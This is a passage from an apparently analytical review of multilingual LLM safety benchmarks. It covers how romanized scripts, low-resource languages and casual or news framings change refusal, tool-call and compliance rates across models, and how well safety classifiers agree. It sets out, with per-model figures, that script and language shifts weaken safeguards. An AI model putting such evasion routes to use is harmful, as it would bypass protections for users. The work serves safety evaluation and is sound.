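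Russian is a problem for the conclusion that script identity governs the effect, whatever the baseline was. It has a non-Latin script and plenty of training text, so romanized Russian should behave like romanized Korean if the conclusion is right. On Qwen, however, romanized Russian apparently drew far fewer non-refusals than English did.

French could have been the most useful case in the benchmark because it was converted out of the Latin script rather than into it. French in Cyrillic letters hardly exists in training data, so models should have refused it less if refusal depends on familiar strings or on the amount of text in a script. Refusing every prompt would count against both explanations, but the French result is another exact zero, so it is weak evidence until someone repeats it.

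The high rates for romanized Hindi, Korean and Chinese don't depend on these doubtful cells. The large drops for Arabizi that Zbib and colleagues found in small Qwen models are consistent with those rates. The benchmark supports the claim that romanization greatly reduces refusals in some small models, but not the further claim that resource level plays no part.

### Harm signals in ordinary translations

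Ifebi and colleagues trained their activation classifiers, called probes, separately for each language and layer of the three models. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. AUC was at least 0.85 for languages in Tiers 1 to 3, but fell close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the late layers. A second measure compares how near each prompt lies to its own group, harmful or harmless, and to the other group. For Guaraní it was around zero or negative in every model, which means the two groups overlapped almost completely.

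The researchers then measured the angle between the direction that represents harm in English and the one that represents it in each other language. An angle of 0° would mean the directions are the same, and 90° would mean they are unrelated. Tier 1 languages were at 40° to 65°, depending on the model, and Tier 4 languages at about 85° to 90°. Ifebi and colleagues infer that harm expressed in a low-resource language barely registers along the refusal direction, which they computed from English prompts. The refusal mechanism would then be intact but receive too little input. However, the angles add less evidence than they seem to, because activations have thousands of dimensions and two random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular. A probe that finds little real signal will therefore almost always produce an angle close to 90°.

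The Swahili results better support the weak-signal explanation. Although probes could detect harm in Swahili prompts, harmful and harmless prompts hardly separated along the main refusal direction in any of the three models. Swahili uses Latin letters, so script isn't the cause of this weak separation.

All of these measurements used standard translations. Inside the models, the harm signal was strong in Hindi, Arabic and Korean but weak in Yoruba and Zulu, which are written in Latin letters, so its strength tracked resource level rather than use of the Latin script. The claim that romanization makes the harm signal collapse is an inference from the models' answers. The benchmark already contains romanized versions of every harmful and harmless pair, so the same probes could test the claim directly.

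Even for ordinary translations, Ifebi and colleagues describe the link between these measurements and the models' behavior as a correlation. They did not test it by intervening on the activations. Languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal in Aya (r = −0.79) and Llama (r = −0.68) but a stronger one in Qwen (r = 0.53), so a single explanation may not fit all three models.

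### Tool calls in seven languages

A model's actions can be easier to score than its answers. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests that each came with a web address and recorded whether the model called a tool to fetch the page. They translated 296 requests into six languages. The page and the system prompt stayed in English, and the prompt told the model to consider whether fetching was appropriate and safe.

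The models called the tool for 46.9% of the English requests and, on average, 67.4% of the requests in other languages. Every model's average was higher outside English. A tool call is a less serious failure than a harmful answer, since the model can still refuse after reading the page. But software can count tool calls directly, so no judge has to interpret text in Igbo or Lao.

The next table compares the increase over English with the size of each language in mC4, a multilingual web corpus with 2,733 billion English tokens.

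| Language | Script | Tokens in mC4 (billions) | Increase in tool calls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese characters | 39 | 7.0 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 24 | 11.0 |
| Swahili | Latin | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| Haitian Creole | Latin | 0.2 | 30.2 |
| Lao | Lao | 0.1 | 28.3 |
| Igbo | Latin | 0.09 | 27.5 |

Lao and Igbo are nearly a matched pair, which most studies lack. They have about the same amount of text in mC4, but Lao uses its own script and Igbo uses Latin letters. Their increases differ by less than one point. For languages in their usual scripts, the amount of text predicts the result much better than the script does. But this pattern doesn't hold for every model. The two open models with 27 and 31 billion parameters showed an average increase of 7.9 points in Chinese and Hindi and 6.8 points in the four languages with less text. Nawal and colleagues caution that nobody outside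 the developers knows how much of each language was in the models' training data.

One simple way script might matter is through the number of bytes each character takes. Across the seven languages, bytes per character had almost no correlation with tool calls (r = −0.16). With so few languages, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.7, so this result alone rules out little. Igbo is a clearer counterexample, because it averages 1.14 bytes per character, much like English, and still has one of the largest increases.

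Translation errors explain part of the gap between languages. Nawal and colleagues translated the requests back into English and gave them to four commercial models released in 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1). The models fetched the page for 39.1% of the original English requests, 73.3% of the Igbo requests, and 50.0% of the Igbo requests translated back into English. About a third of the Igbo gap therefore remained when the models were reading English, presumably because translation had changed the wording. The rate for Chinese requests was 44.0%, and 45.6% after translation back into English, so wording alone could account for the whole Chinese gap.

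When given harmless requests to summarize the same pages, the four commercial models called the tool about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo. The gap in tool-call rates between harmless and harmful requests was 56.5 percentage points in English and 22.0 in Igbo. In four smaller open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the gap fell from 35.5 points in English to 1.4 in Igbo, so they fetched pages for harmful Igbo requests almost as often as for harmless ones. Because models fetch pages by default, a model that fails to detect the harm in a request will usually fetch the page, whether or not it interprets the rest correctly.

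### Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters

If non-Latin characters caused the extra tool calls, romanizing the requests should reduce those calls. Nawal and colleagues converted the Hindi requests to ITRANS and the Chinese ones to pinyin, then gave them to the four commercial models. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a tool call. The Igbo column is from the main experiment.

| Model | English | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, ITRANS | Chinese characters | Pinyin | Igbo |
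|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 67.2 | 23.6 | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2 | 44.1 | 76.3 | 44.1 | 74.5 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 39.9 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 64.9 | 88.5 | 64.2 | 91.5 | 88.5 |
| Average | 39.1 | 43.4 | 69.7 | 43.9 | 74.4 | 73.3 |

Romanization raised the rate in every model, by an average of 26 points for Hindi and 30 for Chinese. In their usual scripts, Hindi and Chinese were within 5 points of English on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 fetched fewer pages in both languages than in English. Most of the gap with English therefore appeared only after the change to Latin letters. Nawal and colleagues understate this result when they conclude that removing the original scripts leaves the gap intact.

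This is better evidence of a script effect than the benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues. The models are larger, and they read Hindi and Chinese well in their usual scripts. The outcome can be measured without an automatic judge. The romanized requests came from the same translations as the native-script ones, so translation errors can't explain the increase.

Scarcity of text remains a possible cause. In all four models, the romanized rates are close to the rate for Igbo, which has less than 0.5% as much text in mC4 as Hindi. Gemini's rate barely changes with either romanization or Igbo, and GPT-4.1 fetches about 90% of the pages in both cases. Romanized Hindi may therefore be something like a low-resource language for these models. But the match could be partly a coincidence, because Gemini's rate varies among languages with little text. It called the tool for every request in Lao and Haitian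 Creole.

Both romanization schemes also produce unusual text. Few Hindi speakers would type ITRANS to a chatbot. Many people use pinyin to type Chinese, but the keyboard software converts it to characters. A test with informally romanized Hindi could give a smaller effect, because the models have probably seen more of it than of ITRANS.

Unlike in their other tests, Nawal and colleagues didn't test harmless romanized requests, check how well the models understood the romanized text, or report how harmful the final answers were. A model might call the tool because it missed the harm in a sentence it understood, or because it couldn't understand the sentence and opened the page to see what the user wanted. In the usual scripts, the four models could restate the purpose of 98% of the Hindi requests and 95% of the Lao ones, yet they fetched far more pages for the Lao requests. Fetching can therefore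 increase greatly without misunderstanding, but this doesn't show why the models called the tool for requests in ITRANS and pinyin.

### Refusals and failures to answer

After a model fetched the page, GPT-4o rated its final answer for harm. In the four commercial models, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi and 60.7% in the four languages with less text. In the smaller open models, it fell from 64.3% in English to 58.4% in Chinese and Hindi and 52.7% in the other four languages. The open models' results alone would suggest that small models are safer in Igbo than in English.

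To find out, Nawal and colleagues had a second model sort the answers that GPT-4o had rated as not harmful into refusals and failed answers, which were generic, incoherent or based on a misunderstanding. In a separate test without the tool, the models had to state in English what each request meant. The table gives the percentage of requests they understood in that test, and the percentages of refusals and failed answers among the sorted answers. The second model considered the few remaining answers harmful.

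| Language | Small open models: understood | Refused | Failed | Commercial models: understood | Refused | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.2 | 70.1 | 23.8 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 5.5 |
| Chinese | 93.6 | 60.8 | 37.5 | 98.9 | 81.6 | 12.9 |
| Hindi | 82.3 | 47.9 | 49.6 | 97.8 | 92.2 | 4.5 |
| Haitian Creole | 48.4 | 42.1 | 54.2 | 91.8 | 85.5 | 10.0 |
| Swahili | 44.0 | 43.6 | 54.2 | 90.8 | 82.4 | 12.0 |
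| Lao | 27.1 | 23.3 | 71.2 | 94.7 | 88.2 | 8.2 |
| Igbo | 10.0 | 27.3 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 27.8 |

In the small models, most of the non-harmful answers in Lao and Igbo were failures. Across the four languages with the least text, refusals stayed at about a quarter of all answers, as in English, while failed answers rose from an estimated 8% to 22%. The drop in harm came mainly from requests the models didn't understand. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, the models gave harmful answers to 68% of the requests they understood in English and 71% in those four languages. For requests they didn't understand, the rate fell from 64% to 54%.

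Nobody checked the sorting of these answers by hand, and some generic answers may be deliberate attempts to avoid helping. Nawal and colleagues tried counting generic answers separately when they instead fixed the language of the answer. Among non-harmful answers that the small models had to write in Igbo or Swahili, this lowered the share that failed or cited language difficulties from 79.2% to 62.5%, still far above the 17.9% that were refusals.

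When a model misunderstands a prompt and gives a confused answer, Nawal and colleagues' harm score counts the answer as safe, while Ifebi and colleagues count it as a successful attack. The same behavior could therefore make a language look safe in one study and dangerous in the other. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, gave confused answers to about 30% of harmful code-mixed prompts. A score with only safe and unsafe categories would have rated the model 96% safe. No one has separated confused answers from harmful ones for romanized Korean, Hindi or Chinese prompts, so the share of harmful answers behind the rates of 97% to 99% is unknown.

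### Languages with two standard scripts

A language that people routinely publish in two scripts would provide a cleaner test. Serbian is the most obvious candidate because its readers use both Cyrillic and Latin, and a program can convert one into the other almost letter for letter without losing information. If a model refused equally often in both scripts, that would suggest the drops in refusals for romanized Hindi come from rare or irregular text, not from Latin letters as such. If it refused less often in one script despite understanding both equally well, scarcity of ordinary text would be a weaker explanation.

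Comparing Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin would still leave some differences in training data. Croatian and Bosnian are very close to Serbian and use Latin letters, so a model has in effect seen more of the language in Latin than Serbian text alone would suggest. Developers might also have included only one script in their safety data. Researchers would have to count the text in each script and test harmless requests alongside the harmful ones.

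Kazakh allows a different comparison because Kazakhstan mainly uses Cyrillic but has been preparing to move to a Latin alphabet, in which Kazakh text is still scarce. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,717 prompts written by Kazakh speakers in Cyrillic, with English translations. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of them, with rates from 5.5% to 53.8% across eleven risk categories. Many of the prompts resemble questions from a child or teenager and don't ask for instructions, so a supportive answer may often be better than a refusal. Converting the prompts into the Latin alphabet would make it possible to compare refusals of the same prompts in both scripts. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Kazakh or for Serbian, which is also written in both scripts.

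Researchers could use Hindi and Urdu to test whether Latin letters matter. In everyday speech, the two languages share their grammar and most common words, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu uses a Perso-Arabic script. Both have substantial training text. Formal Hindi and Urdu draw on different vocabularies, so researchers would need to choose sentences that sound the same in both. They could then compare each sentence in Devanagari, in Perso-Arabic script, and in a romanized version that is the same for both languages.

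## South Asian benchmarks where romanized or chat-style prompts fared no worse

Two South Asian benchmarks offer only weak evidence against the experiments in which romanization weakened refusals. In IndicJR, which covers 12 languages, romanizing the prompts cut a measure of "jailbreak success" by almost half, but the benchmark compared scripts only on harmless tasks. In BanglaSafe, a Bengali benchmark, casual "Banglish" prompts drew fewer unsafe answers than formal Bengali ones, but the Banglish prompts are mostly in Bengali script. A third benchmark, BanglaShield, romanized harmful requests, and four of the six models it tested complied more often when the requests were in Latin letters.

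### Harmless tasks in adversarial wrappers

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, usually by disguising a harmful request. Most of the 45,216 prompts in *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) instead contain a harmless task based on a Wikipedia passage, inside a wrapper that imitates a jailbreak, for example by giving the model a role to play or demanding a particular output format. *IndicJR* tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Grok-4, several versions of Llama, and Sarvam 1 Base, a model built for Indian languages.

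For nearly all the prompts, the model had to answer in JSON, giving a decision (REFUSE, COMPLY or ABSTAIN) and a short justification. An answer to a wrapped prompt counted as a successful jailbreak if the model wrote COMPLY or a detector found unsafe content. Answers with broken formatting counted as ABSTAIN.

The model therefore only had to declare that it would comply. In one worked example, the wrapper demanded output in YAML, but the model returned JSON with the decision COMPLY and a one-line justification. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri still scored the answer as a successful jailbreak.

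The tasks are harmless, so a high score doesn't mean a model is dangerous. A model could score low because it resisted manipulation, but also because it refused a harmless request, misunderstood the prompt or broke the format.

A smaller set of 2,580 prompts had no format requirement, and any answer to a wrapped task counted as a success unless it contained a refusal phrase. Every model scored between 0.93 and 1.00, which means only that the models did the harmless tasks. The JSON requirement seems to have caused many refusals. GPT-4o had the lowest jailbreak score in JSON, at 0.508, but it also refused 65% of the harmless prompts that had no wrapper. It refused none of those prompts when JSON was not required.

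### Lower scores in all 12 languages

To compare scripts, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri romanized the wrapped tasks with software from the Indian research group AI4Bharat. They also made a version that mixed native-script and romanized lines. The average score fell from 0.755 in native script to 0.416 in romanized text and 0.488 in mixed text. The table gives the scores by language, averaged over the 12 models.

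| Language | Native | Romanized | Mixed | Change when romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.800 | 0.369 | 0.364 | −0.431 |
| Kannada | 0.799 | 0.402 | 0.501 | −0.397 |
| Odia | 0.796 | 0.418 | 0.467 | −0.378 |
| Punjabi | 0.756 | 0.395 | 0.486 | −0.361 |
| Bengali | 0.767 | 0.410 | 0.566 | −0.358 |
| Hindi | 0.750 | 0.394 | 0.505 | −0.356 |
| Gujarati | 0.761 | 0.406 | 0.389 | −0.355 |
| Nepali | 0.743 | 0.399 | 0.410 | −0.344 |
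| Telugu | 0.669 | 0.372 | 0.427 | −0.297 |
| Marathi | 0.700 | 0.406 | 0.475 | −0.294 |
| Malayalam | 0.717 | 0.460 | 0.571 | −0.258 |
| Tamil | 0.679 | 0.448 | 0.575 | −0.231 |

The romanized scores lie between 0.37 and 0.46, so the languages with the highest native-script scores generally had the largest drops. The size of the drop doesn't match how much romanized text is available. Romanized Hindi is far more common in web text than romanized Marathi, yet Hindi's score fell further.

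Urdu had the largest drop. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) reports that models translate romanized Urdu less accurately than Urdu in Perso-Arabic script, and attributes this partly to inconsistent spelling. Trouble reading romanized Urdu could therefore explain some of the drop, although AI4Bharat's software probably spells more consistently than people do.

The differences between models were much larger than those between languages. Gemma 2 9B fell by 0.636 and Cohere's Command-A by 0.591, while GPT-4o fell by 0.092, Qwen 1.5 7B by 0.015 and Sarvam by 0.001.

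Pattnayak and Chowdhuri suggest that tokenization explains much of the effect. They correlated the change in score with the share of Latin letters in the text and with its bytes per character. The correlations were 0.31 and −0.32 for romanized prompts, and 0.32 and −0.29 for mixed prompts. Correlations of this size account for only about a tenth of the variation, and the two measures largely overlap because Latin letters take fewer bytes.

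The direction of the correlations doesn't fit the explanation well either. Romanization almost always lowered the score, so a positive correlation with the Latin share means the score fell less for prompts with more Latin letters. Tokens per character, a more direct measure of tokenization, had a correlation of only 0.09 for romanized prompts and 0.10 for mixed ones.

Romanized text takes fewer tokens than native script in Llama 2, but tokenizers designed for Indian languages reverse this pattern, according to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026). Sarvam-1's tokenizer uses 1.55 to 1.86 times as many tokens for romanized text as for native script in nine Indian languages. If extra tokens caused the drop, Sarvam's score should have fallen sharply, but it hardly moved. This is weak evidence because only 19% of Sarvam's answers to the wrapped tasks were valid JSON.

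### Refusals, abstentions and broken formatting

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri don't report how often the models chose REFUSE and ABSTAIN in each script, which would help explain the drop. It is also unclear how they treated abstentions. Sarvam has a jailbreak score of 0.959 and an abstention rate of 0.849, which can't both be shares of the same prompts. The score may leave out abstentions, in which case it would cover only about 15% of Sarvam's answers.

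If abstentions count in the total, a model that breaks the JSON format more often in romanized text will look safer. If they don't, a lower score means a larger share of the remaining answers were explicit refusals of harmless tasks. Some of those refusals could be reactions to the manipulative wrapper, but there is no obvious reason why romanization would make a wrapper easier to recognize. Under either counting method, a lower score is not evidence that models protect users better against harmful romanized requests.

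Pattnayak and Chowdhuri reviewed 100 answers in various languages and found no unsafe content. The main problem was unnecessary refusal. Some refusals claimed that the user had provided no text, although the prompt contained it, which suggests that confusion played some part.

How often models refuse harmless prompts is also a poor predictor of how often they refuse harmful ones. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared refusals in English with those in Indian languages. In all 20 comparisons, models refused harmless prompts more often in the Indian language. For harmful prompts, ten comparisons showed a significant difference, some with more refusals in English and others with more in the Indian language.

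Several of IndicJR's figures are inconsistent. Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.978 in the main results but 0.45 in a check of whether a smaller sample gives the same result. In a human audit of 600 answers, 95.4% were in valid format, while the valid-format rates for the 12 models average about 77%. The audit's annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the caption to the audit's per-language results describes the values as "distributed across languages but constrained to match reported aggregates". This suggests that the researchers fitted the figures for individual languages to the totals instead of measuring them.

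IndicJR contains 1,860 harmful prompts. Models failed to refuse between 12% and 21% of the 60 that had no format requirement. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri don't report results for harmful prompts by script. Their introduction describes a dangerous request in Odia that several models answered when it was in native script but often refused when it was romanized, but it gives no counts. Their *IndicSafe* (2026), a separate benchmark in the same 12 languages, includes harmful requests only in native scripts.

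### Formal and casual Bengali

BanglaSafe tests how the wording of a harmful request affects the answer. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 879 prompts about 17 kinds of harm, many of them specific to Bangladesh. A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, and Bengali-speaking annotators reviewed them. The prompts come in five versions, two in English and three in Bengali.

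Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the answers, sorting them into four categories. A refusal gives no practical help, and a policy answer discusses only laws or institutions. A partly unsafe answer names methods or channels without exact details, while a harmful answer gives specifics that someone could use. The table gives the results in percent.

| Version | Latin letters (median) | Partly unsafe or harmful | Harmful only |
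|---|---|---|---|
| English, direct question | 100 | 50.4 | 18.7 |
| English, institutional researcher | 100 | 53.4 | 20.8 |
| Bengali, news investigation | 2.9 | 63.3 | 13.5 |
| Bengali, casual plea | 7.9 | 45.8 | 7.7 |
| Bengali, official with a case file | 18.1 | 55.7 | 14.0 |

Islam and colleagues call the casual prompts Banglish, by which they mean a mix of Bengali and English. The word can also mean Bengali written in Latin letters, but the published example is in Bengali script, with only a few English words, such as "case" and "agency", in Latin letters. BanglaSafe therefore doesn't show how models respond to romanized Bengali.

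It also doesn't show that Latin letters make prompts safer. The official-style prompts contain more Latin letters than the casual ones and drew more unsafe answers. After adjusting for model and version, Islam and colleagues found that prompts with a larger share of Latin letters were more likely to get an unsafe or partly unsafe answer (odds ratio 1.75). Those letters mostly spell English words, often technical terms, so this result is about code-mixing and content.

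The formal and casual prompts also set the model different tasks. The formal ones are worded like the start of a newspaper investigation, while the casual ones are worded as requests to a friend for help or descriptions of a personal emergency. They also use different forms of address and verb endings. Any of these differences could contribute to the 17-point gap, which was in the same direction in 17 of the 18 models.

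The news framing probably matters a great deal. In a sample of 200 partly unsafe or harmful answers to the formal prompts, 194 were written as newspaper articles, with features such as mock bylines and section headings. The models seem to have treated the request as a journalism task and put the harmful information in the article. But only one researcher inspected the answers, and the sample came from the models and harm categories with the highest rates.

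Framing also complicates the comparison with English. Islam and colleagues attribute the 13-point difference between direct English questions and formal Bengali prompts to language, but only the Bengali version asks for a news investigation. Researchers could separate these effects by writing the news request in casual Bengali and the personal plea in formal Bengali, then putting both in Latin letters.

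For BanglaSafe, Islam and colleagues searched 12 public English safety datasets, with 80,587 prompts, for 20 terms tied to harms in Bangladesh, such as *hundi*, an informal system for transferring money, and found one match. Yet models gave fewer unsafe answers to the casual Bengali prompts than to direct English questions. Refusal therefore doesn't seem to require the local terms to appear in English safety data, although developers' private datasets may include them.

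### Agreement between judges and classifiers

Two Bengali speakers checked 300 answers. Claude agreed with them on whether an answer was at least partly unsafe at κ = 0.666 and 0.557, about as well as they agreed with each other (0.586). The annotators' agreement fell to 0.286 when all four categories were used, so the line between partly unsafe and harmful is especially uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all 15,822 answers and rated 50.0% at least partly unsafe, compared with Claude's 53.6%. The two judges ranked the models almost identically.

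Claude wrote most of the prompts and also judged the answers, so the human-written prompts are a useful check. They drew unsafe or partly unsafe answers 47.6% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the generated prompts.

Islam and colleagues also tested two safety filters on the answers. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% as unsafe, and its agreement with the Claude judge was κ = 0.014. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 62.1%, with an agreement of κ = 0.667.

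Llama Guard's flags were almost unrelated to Claude's labels, with κ near zero. If Llama Guard had flagged only answers that Claude also considered unsafe, just fewer of them, κ would have been about 0.27. Islam and colleagues describe the disagreement as a difference in threshold because Llama Guard flagged about the same share of answers as Claude put in its strictest category, but similar shares don't mean that the two selected the same answers.

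The choice of filter would also change the conclusion about writing style. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 74.4% of answers to the formal prompts and 53.3% of answers to the casual ones, a slightly larger gap than in Claude's ratings. Llama Guard flagged 22.4% and 20.1%, respectively.

When Islam and colleagues ran the filters on the prompts alone, both flagged the casual ones about 8 points less often than the formal ones, so casual wording did not make harm easier to recognize, at least for these filters. This somewhat supports the idea that the news framing changed how models responded to harm they could detect.

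### Harmful requests in romanized Bengali

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that the other two benchmarks lack. The researchers gave six models 1,351 prompts in Bengali script, romanized Bengali and a code-mixed form. Of these, 1,037 are requests for harmful help. The other 314 contain offensive language but are not harmful requests, so the researchers expected a useful answer instead of a refusal. A language model romanized the prompts, and nobody checked its output by hand.

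Results on the offensive prompts roughly indicate whether a model understood the romanized text. The table shows them beside each model's rate of compliance with harmful requests, all in percent.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests: Bengali script | Romanized | Suitable answers to offensive prompts: Bengali script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2 | 40.5 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
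| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3 | 41.1 | 80.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 53.0 | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 76.4 | 73.3 |
| Command A+ | 32.0 | 17.8 | 71.0 | 25.2 |
| TigerLLM 9B | 39.8 | 21.9 | 75.8 | 32.8 |
| Average | 35.8 | 34.0 | 78.3 | 63.3 |

The average compliance rate barely changed, but models moved in opposite directions. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude complied with harmful requests more often after romanization, by 3 to 9 points, and handled offensive prompts about equally well in both scripts. Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model built for Bengali, complied much less often but also gave far fewer suitable answers to offensive prompts. Kabir and colleagues conclude that these two failed to understand the text and had not become better at recognizing harm.

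This makes it hard to explain the increase in the other four models by poor comprehension alone. They still seem to have understood the prompts, but their refusals weakened. However, a model can respond suitably to an offensive remark after understanding only part of it, so the check could miss smaller losses of meaning.

An answer that counts as compliance is not necessarily unsafe. In Bengali script, the judges rated about 78% of answers to harmful requests as appropriate, while 36% counted as compliance. These figures total more than 100%, so some answers were both, probably because the researchers accepted information that reduces harm. Only 5% to 22% of answers to harmful requests gave material or direct assistance. Romanization lowered the share of appropriate answers to harmful requests from about 78% to 69%.

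Two language models judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on whether the behavior was appropriate for 81.9% of answers (κ = 0.56), so the smaller changes between scripts, such as Gemma's 3-point change, are less certain than the 9-point increase for GPT-4.1 mini.

Kabir and colleagues replaced about 40% of the words in each prompt with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. This code-mixing had little effect, with an average compliance rate of 36.6%. A moderate change in vocabulary therefore affected the models' answers less than a complete change of script.

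BanglaShield also includes 108 prompts from BanglaSafe's three Bengali versions. Models answered 53.9% of them appropriately in Bengali script and 53.1% after romanization. For prompts from the other four sources, romanization lowered the rate by 10 to 19 points. It may have made little difference to the BanglaSafe prompts because their framing already led to many failures. But with only 108 prompts, a modest script effect could go unnoticed.

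### Comparing the directions

Tests in other South Asian languages often don't measure whether a chatbot refuses. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt and Khosla (2026) had five models classify hate speech in Perso-Arabic and romanized Urdu, among other forms. The models classified between 2.4% and 9.9% of the texts as normal in the original but harmful in English translation. These figures compare Urdu with English, not Perso-Arabic with romanized Urdu. BanglaVeilGuard is a safety filter that classifies prompts in six forms of Bengali but doesn't answer them.

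*Script Sensitivity* (2026) tests how well models predict Sinhala text in native and romanized form, not whether they refuse harmful requests. Experiments with phonetically respelled Hinglish change the vocabulary and spelling as well as the script.

The next table lists the Hindi and Bengali results in percent, including two from studies of several world languages. The measures differ, so only the direction of change is comparable.

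| Study | Language | Request | Measure | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Hindi | Harmless task in a wrapper | Model writes COMPLY | 75.0 | 39.4 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Bengali | Harmless task in a wrapper | Model writes COMPLY | 76.7 | 41.0 |
| Kabir and colleagues | Bengali | Harmful | Compliance, six models | 35.8 | 34.0 |
| Nawal and colleagues | Hindi | Harmful | Tool call, four models | 43.4 | 69.7 |
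| Ifebi and colleagues | Hindi | Harmful | Non-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 99 |

The large falls come from the test with harmless requests, possibly because each test gives a model that can't follow the prompt a different fallback. In IndicJR, the model can choose ABSTAIN, and broken formatting has the same result. In the tool experiment, the default was to fetch the page. Poor understanding could therefore lower one score and raise the other, even if the model's tendency to avoid harm stayed the same.

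Romanizing harmful requests raised Claude Haiku 4.5's tool calls by 42 points in Hindi, but raised its compliance by only 5 points in Bengali. The difference in task may explain much of this gap, but the language and romanization method also differed. A direct test would give one model the same romanized requests with and without the tool.

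## How well models understand romanized text

A model that misreads a harmful request can neither refuse it for the right reason nor give a relevant harmful answer. Refusal rates in different scripts therefore also depend on how well the model reads each script. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the harmful requests it understands, answers the other 10% harmfully, and gives a harmless, off-topic answer to any request it misreads. If it understands every request in native script, its non-refusal rate and its unsafe-answer rate are both 10%. If it understands only 60 of 100 romanized requests, it refuses 54, answers 6 harmfully and misreads 40. Its non-refusal rate rises to 46% and its unsafe-answer rate falls to 6%, although it still refuses 90% of the requests it understands.

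GPT-4's misunderstandings of Arabizi prompts fit this pattern, as do the failed answers that Nawal and colleagues found among small models' apparently safe responses. Tasks with a known correct answer measure more directly how well a model understands the text.

### Triage of patients' messages

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of 3,153 WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers sent to a maternal-health charity in India. The messages are in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Romanized messages make up 56% of the sample, ranging from 39% of the Marathi messages to over 80% of the Hindi ones. The researchers chose the sample to cover every language and message length, so the romanized share of all the charity's messages may differ.

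Eight models labeled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge ("insufficient information"). The prompt gave them rules and a list of emergency symptoms. Human annotators supplied the correct labels. The researchers scored the models by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lower when a model misses messages that belong under a label or applies the label to messages that don't.

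Every model scored lowest on the romanized messages. The five strongest lost between 1 and 8 points on average compared with native script; Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 3. Sarvam-M, a model optimized for Indian languages, lost nearly 7. In Nepali, the gap reached 24 points for one model.

Khullar and colleagues put the average drop in F1 at 8.6%, though no table in the paper shows how they calculated it. They apply it to 56% of the 41 million people the charity has reached since 2014 and estimate nearly 2 million extra errors. This estimate treats the drop in F1 as an error rate and assumes that everyone the charity has reached sends a message for triage, so it is at best a rough indication of scale.

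For safety, the kind of error matters more than the average. The table shows, in percent, how four of the strongest models labeled messages in each script.

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4 | 67.4 |
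| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8 | 25.2 |

The models recognized nearly the same share of emergencies in both scripts, and they dismissed fewer romanized emergencies as non-urgent. Calling an emergency too vague can still delay care, but most of the loss came from routine questions that the models called too vague. One user asked what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy (*8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*). GPT-4o described this as a general inquiry that mentioned no symptoms, but still chose "insufficient information".

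Different people wrote the native-script and romanized messages, so the two groups could differ in content. To control for this, the researchers took 453 prompts from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations that physicians had rated for urgency. GPT-4o wrote native-script and romanized versions in six languages. Five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions, so differences in content can't explain the whole gap.

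### Correct symptoms, wrong decision

Khullar and colleagues then asked whether the models chose wrong labels because they misread the romanized text or despite understanding it. They examined the reasoning that another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote before choosing a label. GPT-5.1 judged whether the reasoning captured the message, regardless of the label, and agreed with human annotators on about 86% of the examples the annotators checked. The table gives the percentage of Qwen's wrong labels on romanized text for which GPT-5.1 judged that the reasoning had captured the message.

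| Language | Patients' messages | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72.6 | 91.8 |
| Punjabi | 46.6 | 82.0 |
| Marathi | 38.7 | 66.5 |
| Nepali | 34.4 | 61.5 |
| Telugu | 26.1 | 30.9 |
| Kannada | 19.4 | 30.5 |

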